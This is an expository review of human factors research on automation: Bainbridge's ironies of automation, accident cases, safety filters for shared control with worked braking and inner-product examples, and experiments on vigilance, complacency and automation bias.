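# How automation affects operators' attention, awareness and skill, and what this means for assistance that intervenes only occasionally

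## What is left for the operator when a task is automated?

Automation is the use of a machine to do a task that a person used to do. Since the 1940s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have asked what happens to the person afterwards. Most automated systems still have an operator, who is responsible for the system even when they aren't controlling it directly. Examples include a pilot using an autopilot, a controller monitoring a chemical plant and a driver using cruise control. Researchers report that operators of automated systems miss failures, lose track of what the system is doing and may, over time, lose the skill to do the task themselves. They disagree about how large these effects are and how widely they apply.

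Most of the classic studies concern machines that do the work while a person watches. In some newer systems, called "occasional assistance" here, the person does the work, and the machine blocks, corrects or replaces the person's input only when a safety limit is near or crossed. With automatic emergency braking, for example, a driver may go months without any intervention before the car brakes by itself to avoid a collision. It is not obvious whether the older findings hold for such systems, so this section starts with what automation leaves the operator to do.

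### Supervising, sharing and trading

In supervisory control, the machine controls the process, while the operator sets the machine's goals, monitors it and occasionally adjusts or overrides it. For example, when a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on a motorway, the driver is a supervisor who watches the road, ready to take the wheel.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) distinguishes shared control, in which a person and a computer work on the same task at the same time, from traded control, in which they work on it at different times. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) gives an example of each. A lane-keeping system shares control by applying torque to the steering wheel while the driver also steers. Adaptive cruise control trades control by keeping a safe distance from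 the car in front until the driver takes over the pedals again. Supervisory and traded control overlap, because the operator usually supervises during the machine's turn.

Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, found that studies often use the term "shared control" without defining it, and that existing definitions conflict. They define it narrowly, as a human and a robot acting together, in one loop of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes warnings, which help a person perceive but leave all the acting to them. It also excludes stability augmentation, the rapid computer corrections that keep some military aircraft flyable, because no pilot could make those corrections unaided. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, used a much broader definition that includes power steering,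 and also a car in which the driver steers while the computer controls the speed. De Winter and colleagues would call the speed control in that car traded rather than shared.

Occasional assistance can be either traded or shared control. De Winter and colleagues class emergency braking as traded control because the machine takes over the task, even though the driver does not hand it over. A system that pushes on the steering wheel only near the edge of the lane fits the definition of shared control for the few seconds that it acts. The classic argument about automation depends on who does the task most of the time and who watches whom, which neither label specifies.

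### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator. This is the central irony in her five-page paper, which is about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She used "irony" strictly, to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect.

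The paper's timing helps explain its reception. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a review that borrows her title, recalls that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators, hoping to eliminate operator error. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, had already questioned that hope in aviation. They describe a 1972 airliner crash near Miami in which the crew were busy with a faulty indicator light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged.

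Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks operators unreliable will try to remove them, but that designers make errors too, and those errors can be a major source of operating trouble. She gave no figures, and wrote that people who had collected such data were reluctant to publish them. The operator gets the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because they suit a person or belong together. Inagaki, following an earlier classification, calls this "leftover allocation".

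The operator is left mostly with watching the automatic system and dealing with it when it fails. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's 1950 research on vigilance, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Plants have tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit was an experimental result, but Bainbridge inferred that it extended to plant operators, for whom she called the task "humanly impossible". Later experiments on missed failures in automated systems tested that inference.

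She added a logical problem that better attention would not solve. When engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and human judgement is a poor standard if it was too weak for the job in the first place. This argument does not depend on experimental evidence, but it applies only where the computer's decisions are beyond the person who checks them.

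Taking over makes heavier demands than watching. It needs manual skill to stabilise the process, and knowledge to work out what has gone wrong.

Bainbridge cited studies of manual skill, in a 1974 collection on process control edited by Edwards and Lees, showing that an experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and quickly with very few actions, while an inexperienced operator makes it swing back and forth around the target. She added, without citing evidence, that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to do and when. If so, an expert who has spent years watching may now control the process like a beginner. Such an operator may set the process swinging, will have to wait for feedback after each move, and will struggle to tell a faulty plant from a misjudged correction. The operator takes over when something is already wrong,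 without the extra skill and lighter workload that the situation requires.

Knowledge of the process raises a similar problem. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often; Bainbridge gave the example of a school subject that readers had once passed an examination in and not thought about since. People also build this kind of knowledge by trying things and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. A remedy for experts who are out of practice might do little for people who never learned the skills.

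The operator also needs a current picture of the process, which Bainbridge called "working storage". It contains predictions about the process and the operator's own decisions and plans, more than raw readings. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over at once from an automatic system does not have that time and must act on minimal information.

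Automatic control can make this worse by hiding faults. A controller that compensates for a growing fault keeps the readings steady, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously and should also monitor the variables they control for unusual movements.

Operators in a plant with frequent alarms spend their days controlling the process and thinking about it, which keeps them in practice. They don't get this practice in a plant where they are almost never needed, so the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, which she called "perhaps the final irony".

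She also thought that the leftover job was bad for the people doing it, because it was very boring and carried great responsibility but gave them no chance to acquire or keep the abilities that the responsibility requires. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. This anecdote may show workers protecting their skill or merely escaping boredom. She also cited a preliminary correlational study by Ekkers and colleagues (1979), which linked controllable processes and a rich pattern of activities with a stronger feeling of achievement but could not show which caused which.

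### Her remedies

According to Bainbridge, the right response to a failure depends on how fast it develops and how simply and cheaply the process can be stopped. A process that can be stopped simply and cheaply should shut down automatically. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Manual shutdown is usable if the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For cases in between, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them.

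She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift to maintain their manual skills. "If this suggestion is laughable", she wrote, the employer must provide simulator practice instead. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need an expensive, realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

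Wiener and Curry noticed that many crew members had already adopted the hands-on remedy without being told to, regularly switching off the autopilot to keep their flying skills. But Strauch reports that the airline whose Boeing 777 crashed on approach to San Francisco in 2013 required its pilots to fly with full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

Bainbridge also gave advice that gets less attention but bears directly on occasional assistance. She recommended that machines meant to counteract human error, from simple interlocks to complex computation, check the effects of the operator's actions. A check on the operator's method has to assume that there is a right way to reach the goal, so it flags competent people who take another route. In a car, a check on effects would detect whether the gap to the car ahead was closing too fast, regardless of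 whether the driver slowed by braking or by lifting off the accelerator. She made an exception for work in which the operator must follow a specific sequence.

Occasional assistance can be built on this principle. In robotics, for example, safety-aware shared control requires a description of what is unsafe but not of what the person is trying to do. Bainbridge offered the advice as design reasoning, with no experiment comparing the two kinds of check. She also observed, citing a 1979 simulator study of pilots, that people in manual control often see the results of their actions within a few seconds and correct their own errors. A machine that corrects too early would take away that chance, so a designer who uses a check on effects must still decide how long the machine should wait.

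### What later accidents add

Barry Strauch, who investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, points out that Bainbridge cited no specific accidents. He compares her predictions with accidents from the following decades, several of which he had helped to investigate.

Bainbridge described an operator who takes over, sets the process oscillating and cannot tell whether the system or his own correction is at fault. The closest match is a later accident on a cruise ship. The captain and staff captain had entered unsuitable settings into the ship's automatic navigation system, and when the ship began to wander they raised the system's steering limit, which made the turns worse. They then handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. The second mate did not know about the settings. When he saw the turns growing, he switched the system off and steered by hand.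 His corrections set off larger and larger swings until the ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people aboard were injured.

Bainbridge's remarks on monitoring and on hidden faults both apply to an incident in which a Boeing 747SP lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with steadily increasing inputs until it reached its limit and disengaged, and the aircraft fell into a spiralling dive before the crew recovered. In a third case, controllers of an oil pipeline in Michigan misread the alarms from a rupture for more than 17 hours, and the supervisors they called in accepted the wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge had warned that a supervisor who has not kept up the relevant knowledge will be no better able to take over.

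These cases show that what she described can happen and can do great damage, but not how often it happens, because Strauch picked accidents that illustrate her points and nobody writes a report on the flights where automation prevented an error. He says that accidents became rarer over the same period. Around 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year, and by 2017 it had gone several years without a fatal one. He credits better hardware, software, procedures and training, among other things, but still considers the ironies unresolved.

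The accidents also don't support every part of Bainbridge's argument equally. In Strauch's account, the second mate had trouble because he lacked a current picture of the ship and did not know how others had set it up. Nothing in the account suggests that he had lost a skill he once had. The case is good evidence for what Bainbridge said about working storage but little evidence of skill loss. For skill loss, Wiener and Curry had only the reports of people who trained pilots, and they knew of no accident that investigators had attributed to it. Four decades later, De Winter and colleagues still call the experimental evidence from work with automation scarce. Bainbridge's case for hands-on practice depends most heavily on skill loss, which was among her least tested premises.

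### When the machine watches the person

Bainbridge's argument starts from a division of labour in which the machine acts and the person watches. Occasional assistance reverses these roles. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues argue for this reversal in cars in *Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*. They say people are probably inadequate supervisors of driving automation, so the person should remain the primary driver, with an eye tracker to detect distraction and computer control only if needed.

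By Bainbridge's reasoning, assistance that intervenes only occasionally looks like a large improvement. A machine can watch for a rare event all day without getting worse at it. A driver who steers on every trip stays practised at ordinary steering and knows what is happening on the road, because driving requires it. But her question about who notices a broken alarm still applies fully to a system that may stay silent for a year, because a failed system looks the same as a working one until it is needed.

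An intervention can also mislead. Wiener and Curry describe a twin-engine airliner with a device that acted only if an engine lost power during takeoff or the initial climb. The device feathered that engine's propeller, turning the blades to reduce drag, so that the crew would not hurriedly shut down the wrong engine. Shortly after one takeoff, a broken hose in the sensing mechanism triggered the device on a healthy engine. The crew promptly shut down the other engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life. Although the device monitored an engine rather than a pilot, it resembled occasional assistance because it acted rarely and without being asked, and the crew had only moments to work out what it had done.

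Bainbridge's "final irony" may also apply here in a narrower form. A driver whose car corrects every skid still practises the rest of driving, but not skid recovery. The driver will need that skill in a skid if the system fails or they move to a car without it. Bainbridge did not consider this case, and her evidence does not settle it.

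## How does assistance that acts only near danger work?

How much practice an operator loses to occasional assistance depends on how early the assistance acts and how much of the operator's input it lets through. Engineers often call this kind of assistance a safety filter, because commands pass through it on the way to the controls. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide a safety filter into three parts. The monitor tests whether a command would put the system in danger, the fallback policy supplies an action that would keep it safe, and the intervention scheme determines what reaches the controls when the command and the fallback action conflict. In automatic emergency braking, the monitor compares the gap ahead with the distance the car needs to stop, the fallback is hard braking, and the intervention scheme lets the brakes override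 the accelerator.

The monitor has to predict danger early enough to prevent it. When a car is two metres from a wall and heading towards it at motorway speed, neither the driver nor a computer can prevent a crash. Engineers therefore define a "safe set" of states, from each of which at least one available action keeps the system in the set. If the system starts in the safe set and the filter rejects every command that would take it out, the system stays safe whatever the operator does.

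### The 2019 algorithm

*Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) introduced safety-aware shared control using a simulated lunar lander with a main thruster and side thrusters. The fallback controller plans a short way ahead, using a model of the lander's motion learned from data. It is designed to avoid tilting, spinning, moving fast and coming close to obstacles. It has no information about the person's goal, and on its own it would make the lander hover somewhere safe.

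At each moment the algorithm has two inputs, one from the person and one from this controller, and it applies the following rules:

1. If the state is unsafe, send the machine's input to the thrusters in place of the person's.
2. Otherwise, calculate the inner product of the two inputs. If it is zero or more, send the person's input unchanged.
3. If the inner product is negative, send zero.

An inner product multiplies the matching parts of two inputs and adds the results. It is positive when the inputs point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart.

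Suppose the state is safe and the machine's input is (0.5, 0.5). If the person's input is (0.8, −0.2), the inner product is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3, so the person's input passes. If it is (−0.6, 0.3), the inner product is −0.3 + 0.15 = −0.15, so the algorithm blocks it and the thrusters receive (0, 0). In an unsafe state, the thrusters would receive (0.5, 0.5) in both cases.

The rules are quick to compute but crude. Broad and colleagues defined "unsafe" as being within a certain distance of the nearest obstacle, and chose that distance by trial. The test therefore treats a lander drifting away from a rock the same as one speeding towards it. A lander tumbling in open space counts as safe, and only the blocking rule restrains the pilot.

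The inner product compares only the directions of the two inputs, not their strength. If the machine's input is (0.05, 0.05), an operator's input of (1, 1) passes even though it is twenty times as strong. Blocking an input also affects the lander, which falls without thrust.

The algorithm can also block input in a safe state, far from any obstacle. The machine's own input tends toward hovering, while a person who wants to get somewhere has to build up speed, so their inputs are likely to conflict during ordinary flying. Blocking input in open space doesn't count as occasional assistance, though replacing it near an obstacle does. Broad and colleagues didn't report how often the algorithm blocked or replaced input, so it is unclear how occasional their assistance was. In their 20-person experiment, successful flights took longer with the algorithm than without it. Frequent blocking would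 have this effect, but there could be other causes.

### The smallest safe change

A minimal-intervention filter chooses the input closest to the person's that keeps the system within its safety constraints, whereas blocking discards the person's whole input, including any harmless part. If *p* is the person's input, the filter finds the input *u* that minimizes ‖*u* − *p*‖² subject to those constraints. When *p* already satisfies them, *u* = *p* and the filter changes nothing.

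Suppose the only constraint is that the two parts of the input must add up to zero or more. The 2019 algorithm applies the same test when the machine's input is (0.5, 0.5). The person's blocked input from earlier, (−0.6, 0.3), adds up to −0.3, so the filter adds 0.15 to each part to bring the total to zero.

| Rule | Input sent | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with the machine's input | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.12 |
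| Block | (0, 0) | 0.67 |
| Closest permitted input | (−0.45, 0.45) | 0.21 |

The closest permitted input preserves most of what the person asked for. But closeness is measured by the control inputs, and a small change in steering can move a fast car a long way.

The same robotics group published an early version of this approach for systems whose equations nobody has written down. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) describes a predictive controller for a simulated balancing robot and a simulated race car. Up to 100 times a second, the controller tries about 10,000 possible inputs on a learned model of the machine. It discards those that lead to a fall or take the car off the road, then sends the remaining input closest to the person's. To allow for errors in the model, the researchers placed a margin around each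 hazard and tuned its size by hand.

This controller predicts what would happen if the person held the same input for the whole prediction period. Broad and colleagues acknowledged that it will therefore sometimes reject an input that looks dangerous but would be harmless if the person corrected it a moment later. A controller like this can intervene before the person makes the quick self-corrections that Bainbridge described.

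McMahan's selective copilot, described in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), carries out either the person's action or its own, whichever has the higher estimated value when the goal is left out of the calculation. Because it compares values instead of testing a safety limit, it could in principle intervene when there is no danger but its own action has the higher estimated value.

### A car that brakes by itself

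Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 400 ÷ 16 = 25 m. A filter with no margin therefore does nothing until the obstacle is 25 m away, then brakes as hard as it can.

Braking at 25 m works only if the brakes respond at once. With a delay of half a second, the car travels another 10 m before it starts to slow down, which leaves 15 m for a stop that needs 25 m. It hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s (45 km/h). To allow for the delay, the filter has to act 35 m from the obstacle. The filter also needs information about the road surface, because a car that can brake at only 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop even without a delay.

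A larger margin protects against a slow brake, but it also makes the filter take over some stops that the driver would have managed alone. Suppose a driver brakes late but firmly, starting 30 m from the obstacle, and stops in time with a deceleration of about 6.7 m/s², which the car can provide. A filter that acts at 25 m never interferes. A filter that acts at 35 m takes control a quarter of a second before the driver would have braked, and to the driver this feels the same as a rescue.

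A filter can also act gradually. Wang and colleagues point out that switching to the fallback at the last moment restricts the operator least in principle, but can make control switch rapidly back and forth between the operator and the fallback if the operator keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set. A common alternative uses a control barrier function, which measures the remaining safety margin and reaches zero at that edge. The filter makes the smallest change to the operator's input that keeps the margin from shrinking faster than a set limit.

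In the braking example, the number could be the spare distance, meaning the gap to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. Suppose that the filter does not let the spare distance shrink, per second, by more than its current size. The following figures are for a car that is still travelling at 20 m/s when it reaches each point:

| Gap to the obstacle | Spare distance | Least braking the filter allows |
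|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | none |
| 35 m | 10 m | 4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | 8 m/s² |

If the driver doesn't brake, the spare distance shrinks by 20 m each second, so the filter begins to act just inside 45 m. At 35 m it requires half of the available braking, and a driver who is already braking that hard doesn't feel it act. The last-moment filter acts later and much more abruptly. An engineer can make the gradual filter behave more like the last-moment one by letting the spare distance shrink faster.

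*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a filter that monitors a similar quantity, the room that would be left if the vehicle started braking now. When that room falls below a threshold, the filter mixes braking into the command at a fixed ratio. The commands come from a driving program, but the calculation doesn't depend on their source.

### Chaubey and colleagues' guarantee

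A filter that checks only the next moment can let the system reach a state that is safe now but from which every available input leads to a collision. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that provably avoids such states.

Before the system runs, its designers compute a "robust controlled invariant set". From every state in this set, some permitted input keeps the system in the set at the next step, even under the worst disturbance the designers have allowed for. While the system runs, the filter looks only one step ahead and finds the input closest to the person's that keeps the next state in the set. The definition of the set ensures that such an input will also exist at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility.

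Obstacles complicate the calculation because a robot can pass a box on the left or the right, but the average of the two routes goes through the box. Chaubey and colleagues therefore require the robot to be beyond at least one side of each box, and the filter chooses the side that best suits the person's input. In their simulation, the calculation took an average of 1.81 milliseconds per step, which is fast enough to run while somebody is steering.

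The guarantee holds if the system starts inside the set, its motion follows known linear equations that do not change over time, disturbances stay within known bounds, and the filter has the locations of the obstacles. These conditions are hard to meet outside a laboratory. For example, a skidding car does not follow linear equations, because its tyres stop responding in proportion to the steering.

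Chaubey and colleagues tested the filter with 66 people, who used a joystick to guide a simulated robot, shown as a small circle, through a maze to several goals. Everyone did the task with and without assistance, and practiced for two minutes before each run. One group had assistance first and the other had it second. After each run, participants answered six workload questions from NASA's Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. They also rated the statements "I felt safe avoiding obstacles", which served as the measure of trust, and "The agent accurately followed my actions", which measured perceived control.

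With assistance, participants reported a lower workload, felt safer and gave higher ratings for control. All of these differences were statistically significant, though the one for time pressure was weaker. Participants had no collisions in the assisted runs and finished them faster, even after the researchers subtracted the time lost to collisions from the unassisted runs.

The rise in perceived control is surprising because the researchers had predicted only that it would not fall. But the results for perceived control and trust each rest on a single question. People may well agree that the robot followed their actions if it went where they wanted, even when the filter had altered their input.

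The absence of collisions in the study does not show that the filter works when its assumptions fail, because the simulated robot moved according to the same linear equations that the filter used. An experiment with a real robot arm came closer to testing this. An operator steered a 19 mm peg through passages 32 mm wide, and the researchers treated noise, delay and model errors as disturbances of up to 3 mm. The peg hit nothing, but they ran only five trials.

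In the maze study by Chaubey and colleagues, people who used the assistance first took longer in their unassisted run than people who began without it, even though they had already had one run in the maze. Chaubey and colleagues call this "a potential reliance", but it may also reflect caution. One participant reported taking shorter, more aggressive routes with the assistance and moving more slowly without it, always ready to stop. The slower runs do not show that anyone had lost skill, and the whole comparison took place within one short session.

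### How often these filters act

"Minimal intervention" refers to the size of each change, and a filter that makes small changes may make more of them. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off with 83 drivers in a racing simulator. One group drove with a filter that overrode them completely at the last moment, another with a filter that made the smallest sufficient change, and a third without a filter. Both filters used the same estimate of danger, so they differed mainly in how they intervened.

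The last-moment filter was active for 19.7% of the driving time and the minimal-change filter for 30.3%. But the last-moment filter changed the driver's input more, by an average of 0.305 compared with 0.184, on controls that each run from −1 to 1. Drivers felt more in control with the minimal-change filter than with the last-moment one. Ratings from drivers with the minimal-change filter did not differ significantly from those of drivers without a filter, but this does not show that the two experiences were equal. The minimal-change filter greatly reduced the number of times drivers left the track compared with no filter, and the two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

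Both filters acted often, each for between a fifth and a third of the session. But these were mostly ordinary drivers trying to race, and the same filters would presumably act far less on a public road. The filters also had no proof of safety, because exact methods for computing a safe set can handle only about six continuous quantities, and this system used 133 numbers to describe the car and its surroundings. The researchers instead had a neural network learn to estimate danger by trial and error. Whenever a filter acted, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of the correction. Without these arrows, the filters might have felt different to drivers.

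*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a filter guards against faults in the assistance that a pilot is receiving. In the fault scenarios, the filter was active between 67% and 100% of the time. Without it, the faults made the aircraft's tracking error 8% to 77% worse than that of a pilot flying alone. With it, the error stayed within 14% of the pilot's. How often a filter acts depends on the task, the operator and the state of the equipment as well as on the filter's design, so researchers have to measure it in each case. Zhou (2022), in *Safe shared autonomy and evaluation metrics*, proposed measures of how conservative and how permissive a safety controller is, and of how much it intervenes. Such measurements would have shown whether the 2019 lander algorithm intervened only occasionally.

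Some recent systems combine a filter with help towards a goal. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, apply the filter after blending the person's command with the machine's, because the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. Ten people used a simulated robot arm in virtual reality to put cubes in a basket, with and without the blending and with different kinds of collision avoidance.

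Some participants preferred no assistance, and others preferred the blend with the filter. Neither group favoured the filter alone, the version closest to occasional assistance, although it had the fewest collisions. With so few participants, the study found no significant differences in workload between any two versions, and the researchers treat the collision counts only as a trend. In separate tests without a human operator, the filter still let the arm touch obstacles briefly, because it works in discrete steps and approximates the constraints.

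All of these filters alter the operator's input. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) presents a gentler form, in which the operator feels the correction as a force on the controls and keeps full authority over the robot. The method learns from each user's demonstrations when the force should begin and how strong it should be, which engineers usually tune by hand. Because the operator can push through the force, safety depends on the operator's response as well as on the filter.

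## Why do people stop checking a machine that usually works?

Operators have little reason to check a reliable machine, because they almost never find a fault. Similarly, emergency braking may not activate for a year, which gives the driver little reason to wonder whether it still works. Human factors researchers call it "complacency" when an operator checks an automated system less than the situation requires and so misses its failures or notices them late. Experiments have repeatedly shown that people miss such failures, but researchers agree much less on whether the operators are at fault and whether "complacency" explains anything.

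### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but the longer they had been on watch, the more often they missed the blips on their screens. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his "Clock Test", observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small regular steps and had to report an occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about the crews of armoured vehicles, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

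A 10% fall is serious for someone hunting submarines, but it is much milder than Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests. Later experimenters confirmed the decline in many tasks. At least half of the loss usually comes within the first 15 minutes.

When observers' detection rate falls, they may have become worse at telling signals from other events, or more reluctant to report signals. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. Suppose an observer at first reports 80% of signals and 10% of other events as signals, and an hour later reports 70% and 5.5%. Sensitivity, d′, is z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It is 2.12 both times, so the observer has become more reluctant to report signals but can tell them from other events as well as before.

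According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, many studies find this second pattern, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare the signals are. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events. If so, much of the classic decline comes from people coming to expect few signals, and their alertness may be intact.

People who start with frequent signals go on to detect more than people who start with rare ones, whichever rate they face later. Operators of reliable automation start at a disadvantage because the signals they are supposed to find are its failures, which are rare.

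The number of things to watch also matters, though the evidence conflicts. Jerison (1963) gave observers three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although their observers missed signals throughout. All these observers had to do was watch, with no machine watching for them, whereas a pilot usually has an automatic monitor and several other jobs.

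### The 1993 experiment

One of the first direct tests of complacency found none. As Prinzel (2002) recounts in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) gave people a simulated air traffic control task, with or without an aid that advised them on preventing collisions. The aid failed once early and once late in a two-hour session. Participants responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, whereas growing complacency should have made them slower.

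Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, suspected that the session had been too short and had given participants too little else to do. Pilots' incident reports suggested that complacency develops when a pilot has many jobs at once. They therefore gave 40 people three tasks in a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the engines. The routine detected and corrected most engine malfunctions, and participants were supposed to notice and deal with any it missed.

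The experimenters varied how reliable the routine was. For some participants it caught 87.5% of malfunctions (14 in every 16) throughout, and for others it caught 56.25% (9 in every 16). For the rest it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions.

Participants detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the engines, and they detected nearly all of the failures whether reliability was constant or varied.

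The single-task result probably explains why Thackray and Touchstone found no complacency. Their two-hour session was probably long enough to show it, since the 1993 effect appeared within 20 minutes.

The low-reliability group's poor performance is harder to explain. Prinzel reports that people did equally poorly with either constant level, yet he also describes complacency as a false sense of security that develops with highly reliable machines. A monitor that misses 7 of 16 malfunctions gives people no good reason to feel secure. Average reliability doesn't explain the result either, because the varying routine caught about 72% of malfunctions on average, between the two constant levels. People may settle into a fixed way of dividing their attention when a machine performs consistently, whether well or badly, and reconsider it when the machine's performance changes. The results are consistent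 with this explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

These participants saw repeated failures, which is rare for operators of a good system. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore used only one failure in a 30-minute session. Participants monitored a simple display, a complex display, or the complex display while doing other tasks. Those with the simple display and those doing other tasks were more likely to catch the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. Those who monitored only the complex display did equally well in both periods.

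The simple condition probably reproduced Mackworth's decline in a dull task, and the complex display on its own resembles the tasks in which Adams found little decline. The multiple-task condition is closest to a cockpit, and its results suggest that detection can drop within half an hour even if the participant has never seen the machine fail.

The effect also persisted when researchers changed the display and the participants. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the engine gauges to the middle of the screen to test whether people had missed failures because the gauges were off to one side. Participants whose automation had constant reliability still monitored it poorly. Experienced pilots showed the effect too, as did air traffic controllers using an aid to detect conflicts between aircraft. An hour of practice did not remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their review,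 *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that the effect occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency as a result of how people divide their attention. When a manual task needs constant correction and an automated task seems to run without help, the operator gives more attention to the manual task. If no failure follows, this approach appears to work, which gives the operator another reason to continue with it.

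Researchers can test this without relying on missed failures by recording eye movements. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded where controllers looked while an aid helped them detect conflicts. The controllers looked at the radar display less often with the aid than without it. When the aid missed a conflict, fewer of them found it than when they worked unaided.

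In some experiments, however, people looked at the reading that showed a fault and still failed to respond to it. This is consistent with the attention account, since people can look at a gauge while thinking about something else. But that possibility also makes the account harder to test, because an eye tracker cannot show whether someone took in what they saw.

Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose instead that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload falls, so someone with little to do has less attention available when trouble comes. If so, people should monitor worst when they are underloaded. But in the 1993 experiments, people monitored very well with only one task and badly with three, which fits competition between tasks much better. Young and Stanton's theory may still apply to long stretches of undemanding work, which those experiments did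 not include.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) shows that a computer simulation of learning can reproduce several of the main findings, including the effects of constant reliability and task complexity. It also reproduces the recovery that follows when the operator temporarily regains control. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) improved monitoring with a related remedy, changing the task allocation. The simulation shows that one learning process could cause all the effects it reproduces, though a different process might cause them too.

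People also differ in how much they rely on automation. In experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray in the early 1990s, operators' choice between manual and automatic control depended on how much they trusted the machine compared with themselves. Prinzel found that confidence in one's own monitoring reduced the potential for complacency, but also limited the use of automation to manage workload and increased other undesirable mental states.

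The division of labour in the 1993 experiment resembles that of occasional assistance. Participants flew by hand while a machine monitored the engines, much as a driver steers while a safety filter monitors the gap ahead. This suggests that drivers would be least likely to check the filter when it is consistently reliable and they are busy. The comparison is limited, however, because the participants could see the engine gauges and had a duty to check them, while a driver usually has no gauge that shows whether the filter would act correctly in an emergency.

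### Acting on wrong advice

Complacency concerns how well a person monitors an automated system, while "automation bias" concerns decisions a person makes with the help of a machine's advice or alarms. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which the person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt.

Suppose a computer warns a pilot of a fire in a healthy engine. A pilot who shuts the engine down, even though the temperature gauge and other instruments are normal, commits an error of commission. If there is a real fire but no warning, a pilot who ignores the rising temperature commits an error of omission. The omission is hard to distinguish from complacency, because the pilot has failed to check a system that usually gives a warning.

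*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a highly but not perfectly reliable aid with people who had none. Those with the aid missed events it did not point out, and sometimes followed its advice when it contradicted their training and instruments they knew to be valid. The unaided group did better on the monitoring task.

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

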